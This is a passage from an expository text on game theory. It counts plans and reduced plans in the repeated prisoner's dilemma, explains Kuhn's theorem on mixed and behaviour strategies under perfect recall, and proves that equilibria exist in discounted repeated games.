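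A better answer to the original puzzle is that a player may work out the extra instructions while deciding what to do. In an example from *Sequential Games*, Ann can stay out and get 2, or go in and play a game in which she and Bob each pick one of two options simultaneously. Ann gets 3 if both pick the first, 1 if both pick the second and 0 otherwise. If she thinks Bob is equally likely to pick either, the first option is worth 1.5 to her and the second 0.5. She would therefore pick the first if she went in, but 1.5 is less than 2, so she should stay out. By the time she rules out going in, she has already decided what she would do there. Similarly, the train passenger may have rejected the car only after working out where to park it.

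The textbook concedes that Ann could also compare 2, 1.5 and 0.5 directly and decide to stay out, with no intention about the rest. Rubinstein reserves the term "plan of action" for such reduced plans, but the textbook does not, because both ways of planning are reasonable. However, Ann's private reasoning explains only why she might have a complete plan, not why Bob should expect her to follow the rest of it after she has departed from it.

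Battigalli and colleagues separate planning from acting. They define a plan as a player's belief about what she herself would do after each history. She plans rationally if this belief is optimal given what she expects of the others, and she is consistent if she never takes an action her plan rules out in the play that actually occurs. Neither requirement determines what any player believes after an unplanned move.

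Their example has two firms, Ann and Bob. Ann produces a high or a low quantity, and Bob sees it and responds:

| | Bob produces low | Bob produces high |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann produces high** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann produces low** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

A rational Bob produces the low quantity if Ann produces the high one, and the high quantity if she produces the low one. By the usual argument, Ann foresees this, produces the high quantity and gets 3. But suppose Ann is certain that she will produce the low quantity. Her initial certainty that Bob is rational then restricts only her beliefs about his reply to the low quantity. She may believe that if she produced the high quantity, Bob would too, leaving her with 0. If she does believe this, she produces the low quantity and gets 1, even though both firms plan rationally and carry out their plans, and Ann is initially certain that Bob does. To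 recover the usual result, Battigalli and colleagues also have to assume that Ann would still believe in Bob's rationality after a move she is sure she will not make.

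## How many plans there are

Each player in the two-round prisoner's dilemma has 32 plans, or 8 after merging those that always lead to the same play. With a third round, these numbers rise to 2,097,152 and 128.

### The two formulas

Counting plans begins with counting the histories after which there is still a round to play. Suppose a round can turn out in m ways, one for each combination of the players' actions. There is one history before round one, there are m before round two, m^2 before round three, and m^(T−1) before the last round, T. The total is

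1 + m + m^2 + … + m^(T−1) = (m^T − 1)/(m − 1)

A player with k actions can choose any of them after any history, whatever the plan prescribes elsewhere. The number of plans is therefore k multiplied by itself once for each history:

k^((m^T − 1)/(m − 1))

Neyman and Okada derive the same number in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (2009) as a product with one factor per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, k is 2 and m is 4, which gives 2^5 = 32 plans for two rounds. If player 2 had a third action, m would be 6 and two rounds would have seven histories. Player 1 would have 2^7 = 128 plans and player 2 would have 3^7 = 2,187.

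For reduced plans, let r be the number of combinations of the *other* players' actions, so that m = k × r, and let R(T) be the number of reduced plans for T rounds. With one round, a reduced plan is just an action, so R(1) = k. With more rounds, the player first picks an opening action, in one of k ways. Only r first rounds are then possible, because the player's own part in round one is settled. For each of them the player needs a reduced plan for the remaining T − 1 rounds, and can choose it independently of the others. Plans that differ in any of these choices are not equivalent. Hence

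R(T) = k × R(T−1)^r

Now write R(T) as k^e(T). The exponents follow the rule e(T) = 1 + r × e(T−1), starting from e(1) = 1. This gives e(2) = 1 + r, then e(3) = 1 + r + r^2, and in general

R(T) = k^((r^T − 1)/(r − 1))

The same recursion with m in place of r counts full plans, since a full plan also needs a continuation for each first round that its own opening action rules out. (If r is 1, the others have no choice to make, the sum in the exponent is simply T, and a reduced plan is a sequence of T actions.)

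Authors do not always make clear which of the two they are counting. *Quantum repeated games revisited* (2011) counts full plans and gives 32 strategies for two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, gives 2^(2^n − 1) strategies for n rounds, which is 8 when n is 2. Halpern describes a strategy as a function from histories to actions and counts 2^n − 1 histories of fewer than n rounds. That is the number of histories if each records only one player's actions. If each records both players' actions, there are (4^n − 1)/3. Halpern's formula is therefore correct for reduced plans, though the definition given with it is closer to that of a full plan.

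### The first five rounds

For the prisoner's dilemma, the formulas give these numbers of plans per player. The number of cells in the payoff table is the square of the number of plans.

| Rounds | Plays | Plans | Cells in the full table | Reduced plans | Cells in the reduced table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 2,097,152 | 2^42 ≈ 4.4 × 10^12 | 128 | 16,384 |
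| 4 | 256 | 2^85 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 | 2^170 ≈ 1.5 × 10^51 | 32,768 | 2^30 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2^341 ≈ 4.5 × 10^102 | 2^682 ≈ 2.0 × 10^205 | 2^31 ≈ 2.1 × 10^9 | 2^62 ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 |

By the recursion, each additional round squares the number of reduced plans and doubles the result, while the number of full plans is raised to the fourth power and then doubled. Merging equivalent plans therefore reduces the count by a larger factor with each round. One reduced plan replaces 16,384 full plans in the three-round game and 2^70 in the four-round game. Even so, the reduced table for five rounds is far too big to write out.

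Most of these cells are repeats. The full table for three rounds has 4.4 trillion cells but only 64 different plays, and each play appears in 2^36 cells, or about 69 billion. To produce a given play, each player's plan must prescribe the right action after three particular histories. The plan's other 18 entries can be anything, so there are 2^18 suitable plans for each player and 2^36 suitable pairs.

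The number of plans is so large almost entirely because a player can react to the other's actions in many ways. A player who ignores those actions only has to choose a sequence of T actions. For five rounds there are 32 such sequences, compared with 2.1 billion reduced plans. These sequences are enough to find a best reply to a single known plan, because player 1 can work out in advance how player 2 will respond to each sequence and pick the best one. Checking whether two given plans are in equilibrium therefore takes 32 comparisons per player in the five-round game. This shortcut does not work against an opponent who draws a plan at random, because player 1 may then want to react to what the first rounds reveal about the draw.

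### A hundred rounds

In a game of a hundred rounds, the length of Dresher and Flood's experiment, a full plan has to cover (4^100 − 1)/3, or about 5.36 × 10^59, histories. The number of plans is 2 to that power. To find how many decimal digits a power of 2 has, we multiply the exponent by log10(2), which is about 0.301. This gives

0.301 × 5.36 × 10^59 ≈ 1.6 × 10^59 digits

for the number of plans. The exponent for reduced plans is 2^100 − 1, or about 1.27 × 10^30, so their number has about 3.8 × 10^29 digits.

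Neyman remarks that writing out the number of plans for this game would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. Weintraub (2010), in *Google counts 130 million products to sell (books)*, reports Google's 2010 count of 129,864,880 books. Even at a million letters per book, these would contain about 1.3 × 10^14 letters, and the number of plans has over 10^45 times as many digits. At the same number of letters per book, Neyman's comparison holds for games of 26 rounds or more, or 49 rounds or more if only reduced plans are counted.

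Neyman also observes that any argument about whether an outcome is an equilibrium refers to all possible strategies, which nobody could write down for a hundred rounds. An argument can, however, cover them all without listing them. The backward argument for the two-round game, extended to a hundred rounds, covers every plan in a paragraph. This works because the prisoner's dilemma is so regular. For a game without such regularity, someone has to do the computation, and then the size of the list is an obstacle.

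### Three measures of size

The size of a repeated game depends on how we describe it. The shortest description is the stage game and the number of rounds, T. For the prisoner's dilemma, that means eight payoffs and T, however many rounds there are. The game tree is longer, with an endpoint for each play, and the normal form is the longest of the three.

| Rounds | Stage game and T | Plays in the tree | Digits in the number of plans | Digits in the number of reduced plans |
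|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 numbers | 1,048,576 | 105,218 | 308 |
| 20 | 9 numbers | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 315,653 |
| 100 | 9 numbers | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.6 × 10^59 | 3.8 × 10^29 |

The tree grows exponentially in T, since each round multiplies the number of plays by four. The normal form grows doubly exponentially, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. The number of full plans has about one digit for every ten plays.

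It helps to compare the normal form with the tree directly. Let n = 4^T be the number of plays. Then there are (n − 1)/3 histories at which to act, and 2^T is the square root of n, so a player has

2^((n − 1)/3) plans and 2^(√n − 1) reduced plans.

The size of the normal form is therefore singly, not doubly, exponential in the size of the tree. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) likewise notes that in extensive-form games generally, the number of pure strategies is typically exponential in the description of the tree, so converting to normal form is very inefficient. The square root in the second formula only slows this growth.

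The test games in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) give an idea of how few moves it takes for the number of plans to become a problem. Two players take turns to choose between two branches, and each knows all earlier choices except the one the other player has just made. Player 2 is then in the same position as a player in a repeated game where both players have two actions, and has 2, 8, 128 and 32,768 reduced plans for one, two, three and four moves. Player 1 learns each of player 2's choices one round late and so has less to react to. If both move five times, player 1 has 2^16 reduced plans and player 2 has 2^31.

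Von Stengel and colleagues wanted to solve these games in two ways, from the reduced table and from a description based on the sequences of each player's own moves, whose number grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. When each player moved four times, the tree had 511 nodes, but the matrix needed for the reduced-table method was too large to store. A present-day computer could go further than their 400 MHz Pentium, but not much further, because the number of player 2's reduced plans is squared and doubled with every extra move.

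The choice of measure also affects which methods count as efficient. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. A procedure that looks at each cell of the payoff table once is efficient if the input is the table, but it takes exponential time if the input is the tree and doubly exponential time if the input is the stage game and T. A claim that equilibria of repeated games are easy or hard to compute is therefore unclear unless it specifies the input. With a hundred rounds, even the tree is too large to write out, so any practical method has to work from the stage game.

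### Why most plans have no short description

Tit-for-tat can be described in one sentence, and the same sentence works for two rounds or a hundred. A counting argument shows that plans in general have no such short description, so the long list cannot always be replaced by a fairly simple rule.

Arrange the histories in a fixed order and write 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection. A plan for the prisoner's dilemma is then a string of N bits, where N = (4^T − 1)/3, and every string of N bits is a plan. Now fix any language for describing plans, with each description itself written in bits. The number of descriptions with fewer than N − c bits is

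1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−c−1) = 2^(N−c) − 1

Each description specifies at most one plan. There are 2^N plans, so fewer than one in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than the full listing. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) and *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* use this argument for strings of any kind. With c = 0, it shows that at least one string of each length has no shorter description.

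A full listing of a plan for ten rounds takes 349,525 bits, or about 44 kilobytes. Fewer than one plan in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than this. Fewer than one in 2^1000 has a description more than 1,000 bits shorter, and 1,000 bits is less than a third of one per cent of the full listing.

The argument applies to any language that we fix beforehand, so a cleverer language does not help. We could give a complicated plan a one-word name, but there are few short names, and we could not then use that one for another plan. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* includes the stronger result that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

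The argument also holds without the entries that a plan itself makes irrelevant. A reduced plan, which omits them, is a string of 2^T − 1 bits, and the same count applies. Most reduced plans for a hundred rounds therefore need descriptions of about 10^30 bits.

Neyman and Okada give two reasons why most strategies are too complicated for a short description. One, in a footnote, is essentially the counting argument. The other is that a short description requires an efficient encoding of histories, and some histories have no description shorter than writing them out in full. This second reason matters little here. In the hundred-round game, a player acts on histories of at most 99 rounds, and each round can be recorded in two letters, so no such history takes more than 198 letters. A typical plan takes so long to describe because it covers so many histories, each with an unrelated action attached.

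Named plans, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, are therefore extremely atypical, as are all plans that a small automaton can carry out. A typical plan is harder to identify. Counting proves that the great majority of plans are incompressible, but it doesn't produce an example, and no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string. A player could produce a plan that is almost certainly incompressible by tossing a coin for every history, but could not then describe it to an umpire more briefly than by listing it in full.

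### Games without a last round

If the game has no last round, the histories are countably infinite, so we can number them h1, h2, h3 and so on, starting with the shortest. The plans are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list contains them all. Given any numbered list of plans for the prisoner's dilemma, we can construct a plan that does the opposite of the first plan after h1, the opposite of the second after h2, and so on. This plan differs from every plan on the list, so the list is incomplete. The same argument works for reduced plans if we number the sequences of the other player's actions. It also works for plans that ignore the other player, which are infinite sequences of C and D.

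Any language has only countably many finite descriptions, but the infinite game has uncountably many plans. All but countably many of these plans therefore have no finite description, and the plans cannot all be listed.

Nachbar (1996) concludes in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that no initial belief about player 2's plan enables player 1 to learn to predict every plan player 2 might use. Suppose player 1 has a rule that estimates, after each history, the probability that player 2 will cooperate next. One of player 2's plans is to cooperate whenever this estimate is 1/2 or less, and to defect whenever it is higher. Against that plan, the estimate is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

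## Choosing a plan at random and randomising round by round

The argument for choosing a plan in advance relied on the claim that anyone who decides during the game follows some function from histories to actions. A player who decides by tossing a coin does not, because after the same history they may cooperate in one play of the game and defect in another. Such a player can randomise before the game, by choosing a complete plan at random, or during it, by choosing an action at random in each round.

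A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over plans. The player draws one plan before round one and then follows it, with no further randomness. A behaviour strategy is a function b that gives the probability b(a | h) of each action a after every history h. The player makes an independent draw in every round.

A behaviour strategy takes far fewer numbers to describe than a mixed strategy. In three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma a player has 2,097,152 plans, and since their probabilities add up to 1, a mixed strategy consists of 2,097,151 free numbers. A behaviour strategy consists of 21, the probability of cooperating after each of the 21 histories. Merging equivalent plans reduces the count for a mixed strategy to 127, which is still about six times as many as a behaviour strategy needs.

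A behaviour strategy leaves out any correlation between a player's replies to different moves, but nobody can observe that correlation. Take two mixtures in the two-round game. One gives probability 1/2 each to C-CC and C-DD, and the other gives probability 1/2 each to C-CD and C-DC. Under both, the player cooperates first and then cooperates with probability 1/2, whatever the other player did. The mixtures differ only in that the replies to cooperation and defection are always the same in the first and always opposite in the second. But the other player either cooperated or defected, so only one of the replies is used each time the game is played. However many times the game was played, an opponent could not tell the mixtures apart, or tell either of them from a behaviour strategy that cooperates first and then tosses a fair coin.

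### Kuhn's theorem

Two strategies of a player are equivalent if every play has the same probability under both, whatever strategies the other players use. Either strategy may be mixed or behavioural.

**Kuhn's theorem (1953).** Take a finite game in extensive form in which every move offers at least two actions and no play passes through the same information set twice. Then

1. every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, and
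2. every mixed strategy of a player has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if that player has perfect recall.

Thompson (1952), in the RAND memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits Norman Dalkey with the first part of this result and Kuhn with the "if" direction of the second, and proves the "only if" direction himself. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, credit Kuhn's 1953 paper with both directions of the second part. They add that most textbooks, like Kuhn's lecture notes, prove only that perfect recall is sufficient.

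For a repeated game with perfect monitoring, the proof is short. Fix a player and a mixed strategy. A plan allows a history if it prescribes the player's own action in every round of that history. Let W(h) be the total weight of the plans that allow h, and let W(h, a) be the weight of those among them that choose a after h. The behaviour strategy is

b(a | h) = W(h, a) / W(h)

If W(h) is zero, any probabilities will do. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 13*, makes all actions equally likely in that case.

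The ratio is the conditional probability that the plan the player drew continues with a, given what the player has done so far. The other players' actions are no evidence about which plan that is, since those players don't know which one was drawn. Their actions matter only because the plan may respond to them.

Suppose a player in the two-round game uses tit-for-tat with probability 1/2, C-DD with probability 1/4 and D-DD with probability 1/4. Tit-for-tat and C-DD both open with cooperation, so b(C | ∅) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Both plans can lead to the history CC, but only tit-for-tat cooperates after it, so b(C | CC) = (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The player defects after the other three histories. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the mixture produces two rounds of mutual cooperation with probability 1/2, and so does the behaviour strategy, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

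The general case works the same way. Take any play, let h(t) be its history after t rounds, and let a(t) be the player's own action in round t. A plan allows h(t) exactly if it allows h(t−1) and chooses a(t) there, so W(h(t−1), a(t)) = W(h(t)). Under the behaviour strategy, the probability that the player does their part in all T rounds is therefore

W(h(1))/W(h(0)) × W(h(2))/W(h(1)) × … × W(h(T))/W(h(T−1))

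The intermediate weights cancel, and W(h(0)) = 1 because every plan allows the empty history, so the product equals W(h(T)). This is the probability that the player draws a plan that allows the whole play. If one of the weights is zero, the first zero makes the product zero, and W(h(T)) is zero too, since the weights never increase as the history grows. To get the probability of the play, we multiply by the corresponding probabilities for the other players, who randomise independently. Those are the same in both cases, so the two strategies are equivalent.

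For the converse, let the player make all the draws before the game. For every history h, they draw an action with the probabilities b(a | h), independently of the other draws. Together these actions form a plan, and the probability of getting the plan s is the product of b(s(h) | h) over all histories h. The probability of getting a plan that allows a given play is the sum of these products over all such plans. The factors for the T histories on the play are the same in every product, and the factors for each other history sum to 1. This leaves b(a(1) | h(0)) × … × b(a(T) | h(T−1)), which is the probability that a player who randomises round by round does their part in the play. In the three-round game, the player makes 21 draws and uses three of them.

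So a player who randomises in each round could instead make all the random choices beforehand, and players lose nothing by choosing a plan in advance, as long as they may choose it at random. Conversely, Sorin notes that behaviour strategies are enough because repeated games have perfect recall. Existence theorems for mixed strategies therefore also apply to behaviour strategies.

Equivalent strategies give every play the same probability, but the free choice of actions where W(h) = 0 can make the behaviour strategy lose other properties of the original. Suppose a player is certain to use the plan that defects after every history. This plan does not allow CC, so making all actions equally likely there produces a behaviour strategy that cooperates or defects with equal probability after CC. The two are equivalent, but only the plan can be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium of the two-round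 game. Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, recalls a related example by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, in which the behaviour strategy derived from an optimal mixed strategy is dominated by another strategy when the two are compared by the payoffs they guarantee. No strategy can guarantee more than an optimal one at the start of the game, so the advantage has to arise later in the game.

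### A player who forgets

Suppose a player mixes "always cooperate" and "always defect" with probability 1/2 each. By the formula, the player cooperates in round one with probability 1/2. If they have only cooperated in the rounds played so far, only "always cooperate" is still possible, so they cooperate with certainty, and likewise for defection. Under the matching behaviour strategy, the player tosses a coin to choose the first move and then repeats that move for the rest of the game.

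The player's first move serves as the record of how the coin fell. What if player 1 forgets it, but remembers what player 2 did? In the two-round game, player 1's second choice can then depend only on player 2's first action. Let p be the probability that player 1 cooperates in round one, and q the probability of cooperating in round two if player 2 cooperated in round one. Against a player 2 who always cooperates, the probabilities of player 1's actions are:

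| Player 1's two actions | Mixture of the two plans | Round by round, after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| C, then C | 1/2 | pq |
| C, then D | 0 | p(1−q) |
| D, then C | 0 | (1−p)q |
| D, then D | 1/2 | (1−p)(1−q) |

No values of p and q make the last two columns agree. They agree in the second row only if p = 0 or q = 1, but p = 0 makes the first row zero and q = 1 makes the last row zero. Player 1 cannot make them nearly agree either, because the product of pq and (1−p)(1−q) is at most 1/16, so pq and (1−p)(1−q) cannot both exceed 1/4.

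Thompson's proof that perfect recall is necessary uses the same device in the general case. If a player forgets something, there are two plans whose equal mixture no behaviour strategy can reproduce. This is because any behaviour strategy that allows both resulting plays also allows a play that neither plan does. The proof for repeated games relied on perfect recall implicitly, since the ratio W(h, a)/W(h) depends on the player's own moves in h, and a player who has forgotten those moves cannot use it.

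The forgetful player still has all 128 reduced plans for three rounds, since these never refer to the player's own past actions, but has fewer ways to randomise during play. They can now distinguish only seven situations, one for each sequence of up to two actions by the other player, so a behaviour strategy has 7 free numbers instead of 21. They could still carry out the mixture by drawing a plan beforehand and keeping it on paper, but the paper would then serve as their memory. Whether this is legitimate depends on what the "player" is. Thompson suggests thinking of a team whose members may be unable to agree on a common strategy beforehand or to communicate during play. Such a team has only behaviour strategies. If the members can meet first and toss a coin together, they can use a mixed strategy.

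The difference can affect payoffs. Let player 1 choose a side of a coin in each of two rounds and forget the first choice before making the second. Player 2 sees neither choice and names a side. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both choices are the same side and player 2 named the other one; otherwise both get 0. Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by playing "heads twice" and "tails twice" with equal probability. If player 1 randomises round by round, player 2 can name the side that player 1 is more likely to choose twice, so player 1 can guarantee no more than 1/4. But player 2 cannot hold player 1 below 1/2, since player 1 can always choose twice the side that player 2 names less often. Because these two amounts differ, the game has no value in behaviour strategies and therefore no equilibrium in them. Nash's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Sakos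 notes more generally that an equilibrium in behaviour strategies might not exist without perfect recall.

Forgetting doesn't always reduce what a player can guarantee. For instance, the round-by-round draws that guarantee the value of a repeated zero-sum game need no memory. Thompson also shows that in some games without perfect recall, players can guarantee as much with behaviour strategies as with mixed ones, whatever the payoffs. At the other extreme, Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies*, study games on graphs, which computer scientists use to verify programs. They find that the same game can be almost surely won or almost surely lost depending on the type of randomised strategy considered.

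The first part of Kuhn's theorem can also fail, if a player forgets so much that a play passes through one information set twice. Suppose player 1 in the two-round game cannot tell which round it is. A plan is then a single action, so no plan or mixture of plans can produce cooperation followed by defection, but a player who tosses a coin each round produces that sequence with probability 1/4. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, give examples of failures in both directions. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, define games so that no play can pass through an information set twice. They treat an action as a set of possible plays, and argue that a player cannot sensibly regard a play as possible while being able to prevent it with the current choice.

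Foo and Schipper consider players who have never thought of some of the available actions. Because these players cannot conceive of all their plans at the start, they can mix only over partial plans. If they have perfect recall and do not invent false pasts to explain how they reached a situation, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Every behaviour strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy only if each player's awareness stays constant along every path of play.

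### How few plans a mixture needs

The construction that turns a behaviour strategy into a mixed one can use far more plans than necessary. If a player tosses a fair coin in each of three rounds, the construction gives positive probability to all 2,097,152 plans. The player would behave in exactly the same way by drawing one of the eight sequences of three actions, each with probability 1/8, and playing it regardless of what the opponent does.

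A player can carry out any behaviour strategy in the prisoner's dilemma by making one draw for each round instead of one for each history. Before the game, the player draws a number u(t) between 0 and 1 for every round t. In round t, the player cooperates if u(t) is at most b(C | h), where h is the history that has occurred. All histories of the same length can share a draw because only one of them occurs.

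The support of a mixed strategy is the set of plans to which it gives positive probability. In *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* (1996), Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo prove that every mixed strategy has an equivalent one whose support is no larger than the game tree. Their idea is that a small set of weights describes everything observable about a mixed strategy. We can apply this idea by hand to three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

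For each history h, let W(h, C) be the total weight of the plans that allow h and cooperate there. These 21 numbers determine the probabilities of all plays. The weights of the plans in a mixture, treated as unknowns, must satisfy 22 linear equations, one for each of the 21 numbers and one that makes the weights sum to 1. If the mixture uses more than 22 plans, there are more unknowns than equations, so we can shift weight among the plans without changing any of the 21 numbers. We keep shifting in the same direction until some plan's weight reaches zero, drop that plan, and repeat until at most 22 plans are left.

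For a hundred rounds, the same argument leaves about 5.4 × 10^59 plans, one more than the number of histories. That is still far too many to list, but the number has only 60 digits, so we can write it out, unlike the number of all plans.

Koller and Megiddo also show that an algorithm can convert a behaviour strategy into a small equivalent mixture in time polynomial in the size of the tree. For a player without perfect recall, a small mixture still exists, but finding one from the observable weights is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

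### Infinitely many rounds, infinitely many actions

In a prisoner's dilemma repeated without a last round, a player has uncountably many plans, and a typical mixed strategy gives each plan probability zero. This causes little trouble as long as the stage game has finitely many actions, because there are then only countably many histories. A plan in the prisoner's dilemma is still a string of zeros and ones, but an infinite one. Putting probabilities on plans is therefore like putting probabilities on infinite sequences of coin tosses, or on numbers between 0 and 1 written in binary. Tossing a fair coin after every history corresponds to drawing a number uniformly from that interval.

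The only change Kuhn's formula needs is to read W(h) as the probability of a set of plans instead of a sum of weights. Whether a plan allows h depends on finitely many of its digits, so this probability always exists. The cancelling argument then shows that the mixed strategy and the behaviour strategy give every finite history the same probability. Those probabilities determine the distribution over infinite plays.

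A continuum of actions is harder to handle, and it is common in economics, where firms can set any price. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give a two-move example. Player 1 proposes how to split a sum by naming a number between 0 and 1, and player 2 accepts or rejects. A plan for player 2 is a set of acceptable offers, and some sets of numbers are so irregular that they have no defined length. If player 2's plan is such a set and player 1 draws the offer uniformly, the probability of agreement is undefined.

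An obvious response is to allow only plans whose acceptable offers form a Borel set, meaning a set we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Every such plan has a definite probability of accepting a random offer. The problem returns when player 2 also draws the plan at random. In *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* (1961), Aumann proved that no choice of which sets of plans count as events makes "the plan accepts the offer" an event for plans and offers jointly, even if every set of plans counts as an event.

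The proof uses the number of stages needed to build a Borel set. Some sets need more stages than others, and no countable number is enough for all of them. If acceptance were a proper event, one countable number would have to be enough for every plan. Aumann also shows that a restricted collection of plans is manageable exactly when such a bound exists for it. For example, the plans that accept every offer above some threshold are manageable.

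Aumann's remedy, in *Mixed and Behavior Strategies in Infinite Extensive Games* (1964), was to have the player draw a random number from an outside source, such as a roulette wheel, instead of putting probabilities on plans directly. A mixed strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to each combination of this number and what the player has observed, so each number yields a plan. The rule must be measurable in the number and the observation together, which ensures that the outcomes have probabilities. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, define the strategies using a separate uniform draw for each decision. Each decision may depend on all of the player's draws in a mixed strategy, only on its own draw in a behaviour strategy, and on no draws in a plan.

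In the bargaining game, player 2 could draw u uniformly from [0, 1] and accept every offer x that is at least u. The equivalent behaviour strategy is to accept each offer x with probability x. If player 1 also draws the offer uniformly, they agree with probability 1/2. Player 2 can use one draw for all offers for the same reason that one draw per round was enough in the finite game. Making an independent draw for every possible offer, as in the finite converse, would not work here, because no measurable rule does that for a continuum of offers.

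Aumann used these definitions to prove that players with perfect recall can replace mixed strategies with behaviour strategies if they move countably many times in a fixed order. This covers repeated games without a last round. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call the result a weaker version of Kuhn's theorem, since it doesn't show that perfect recall is necessary, which Schwarz proved in 1974 under mild extra assumptions. The behaviour strategy also matches the mixed one only against a given strategy of the opponents, and a different behaviour strategy may be needed if the opponents play differently. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger find this acceptable for practical purposes. It is enough for a player looking for a best reply, who has nothing to gain from mixed strategies. It is less clearly enough for an equilibrium, because after replacing one player's strategy we still have to check what the others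 could gain by deviating. Heymann and colleagues drop the fixed order of moves, but their theorem applies only when the player makes finitely many decisions, so it doesn't cover games without a last round.

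## Proving that equilibria and values exist

When a repeated game has a known last round, each player has finitely many plans, so the normal form is a finite one-shot game. By Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the game is two-player and zero-sum, it also has a value by von Neumann's minimax theorem. By Kuhn's theorem, the players can then replace their mixed strategies with behaviour strategies. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) proves each existence result in one sentence and covers games in which the players start with private information.

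This argument works for any finite number of plans, so it holds for a hundred rounds as well as for two.

The equilibrium we get from the table need not be subgame perfect. To find one that is, we work backwards. After each history of T − 1 rounds, the players face a one-shot game with only a few actions, and Nash's theorem gives it an equilibrium. Once we fill in those equilibrium payoffs, the round before is also a one-shot game, and we continue this way back to round one. He and Sun (2020) credit the existence of subgame perfect equilibria in such games to Reinhard Selten, who proved it in 1965. Working backwards doesn't use the table of plans, and for finitely many rounds it gives a stronger result than the conversion does, though the proof is longer.

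### Discounting without a last round

If a repeated game has no last round, a player has infinitely many plans, and a game with infinitely many choices may have neither a value nor an equilibrium. *Regularity of the minmax value and equilibria in multiplayer Blackwell games* describes a one-round game by Abraham Wald that has neither.

In that 2022 paper's version, two players each name a whole number, and player 1 wins if player 1's number is at least as large as player 2's. However player 1 randomises, player 2 can name a number so large that player 1 reaches it less than 1% of the time. Likewise, however player 2 randomises, player 1 can name a number so large that player 2 exceeds it less than 1% of the time. So player 1 cannot guarantee any positive chance of winning, while player 2 cannot hold that chance below 1, and the game has no value.

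One response is to let players randomise with finitely additive probabilities. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium. With these probabilities, a player can pick a whole number so that each number has probability zero and the pick exceeds any given number with probability one. If both players in Wald's game do this, player 1's chance of winning is 0 or 1, depending on whose number we average over first. Khan and colleagues reply that equilibria that arise as limits of equilibria in finite versions of a game avoid this problem.

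Discounted repeated games with finitely many actions don't need such a drastic remedy, because their plans form a compact set and their payoffs are continuous. A set is compact here if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The set of numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive is compact, but the set of whole numbers isn't, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges.

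A sequence of plans converges to the plan s if, for each history, there is a point in the sequence after which every plan chooses the same action as s at that history. For example, the plans "cooperate for n rounds, then defect" converge to "always cooperate" as n grows.

To show that the set of plans is compact, we number the histories h1, h2, h3 and so on, and take any infinite sequence of plans. There are only finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these plans choose the same action after h1. We keep those and discard the rest. Infinitely many of the remaining plans choose the same action after h2, so we can thin the list again, and so on for every history. The actions we settle on form a plan s. We then pick one plan from the first thinned list, a later one from the second, and so on. From the k-th pick onwards, every pick agrees with s after h1, …, hk, so the picks converge to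 s. This is an instance of a general result in topology, because the set of plans is a countable product of finite sets and any such product is compact.

Continuity comes from discounting. Suppose each player switches to a plan that agrees with the old one after every history shorter than n rounds. The first n rounds of the play then stay the same. Let M be the difference between a player's highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game. The weights of all rounds after the n-th add up to

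(1−d) × (d^n + d^(n+1) + …) = d^n

so the switch changes the player's payoff by at most d^n × M. This bound goes to zero as n grows, which makes payoffs continuous in all the players' plans together. Against an opponent who always cooperates, for instance, "cooperate for n rounds, then defect" yields 3 + d^n. That approaches 3, the payoff from always cooperating.

### From compactness to an equilibrium

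In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952), Glicksberg proved that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if finitely many players each choose from a compact Hausdorff set and the payoffs are continuous in all their choices together. (In a Hausdorff set, any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.) Discounted repeated games, in which each player chooses a plan, meet these conditions, so they have equilibria.

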